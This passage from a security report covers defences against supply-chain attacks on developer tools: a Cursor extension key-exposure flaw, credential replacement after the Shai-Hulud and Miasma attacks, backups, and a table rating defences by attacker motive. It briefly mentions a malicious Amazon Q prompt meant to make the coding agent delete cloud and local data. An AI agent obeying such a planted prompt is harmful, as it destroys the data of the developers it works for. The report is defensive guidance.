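LayerX has the better argument about how Cursor should be designed. A user who installs a colour theme can't practically let it change colours without also letting it read API keys, and only Cursor can separate the two permissions. The threat is also realistic, because thieves have already published malicious extensions and there is a market for stolen AI keys. Whether Cursor can reasonably prevent the theft matters more than the severity score, and Cursor can probably make the theft much harder.

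Until it does, developers can reduce the damage by using keys with narrow permissions and spending limits. VPN Central's *Cursor extension flaw can expose developer API keys and session tokens* (2026) recommends temporary keys where possible and a company list of approved extensions. Neither step protects the login token that Cursor needs, so a developer who finds a malicious extension should also end all active sessions.

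### Backups and credential replacement

Backups are the main defence against a wiper that has already run. They have to be out of reach of the developer's own credentials, since the Amazon Q prompt was meant to delete cloud storage as well as local files. A separate account that can add backups but can't delete them is safer than a second folder in the same cloud account. The company should also practise restoring its data, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

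After a theft, the company needs to replace every credential the attacker could have reached. Aqua Security missed some, and Cline deleted the wrong token, which left each company open to a second attack. The Miasma toolkit collects credentials from password managers such as 1Password and Bitwarden, according to SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit*, so one infected laptop could also expose accounts unrelated to software development.

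In September 2025, after the first Shai-Hulud attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately, pin npm packages to versions from before the attack, and require phishing-resistant login methods. Replacing credentials has been easier since June 2026, when GitHub began letting business customers revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once. They still have to replace cloud keys, npm tokens and AI keys separately.

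The order of these steps can matter, because revoking tokens while Shai-Hulud's second version was still running could have triggered its deletion step. It is safer to shut down the infected machine first, copy its disk as evidence, and then replace the credentials from a clean computer. Speed also matters, because a thief can use the old keys until the company has replaced them.

### Matching defences to motives

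The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and tests, and they assume the company has set up each defence properly. "Embarrassment" means an attack meant to humiliate the maker.

| Defence | Embarrassment | Theft | Espionage | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of outside contributions | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Least-privilege build pipelines | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
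| Short-lived publishing credentials with release approval | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Provenance checks | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Marketplace integrity checks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Limits on suppliers' access | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Release delays | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Allow-lists | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
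| Agent sandboxes with keys kept outside | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Separation of extensions from stored keys | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Approval of risky commands | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Backups | Weak | None | None | Strong |
| Full credential replacement | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |

The effectiveness of release delays depends most on the attacker's patience, so they rate as strong against theft but weak against espionage. Backups are the most specialised defence because they help almost only against destruction.

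Whatever the attacker's motive, tool makers need least-privilege pipelines, short-lived publishing credentials and a separate approval for each release. Users need to run their agents in sandboxes that hold no keys. Both need a complete list of their credentials so they can replace them all after a breach. Backups are also essential, even though they address only one motive, because a company will rarely know what an intruder wants until the damage is done.
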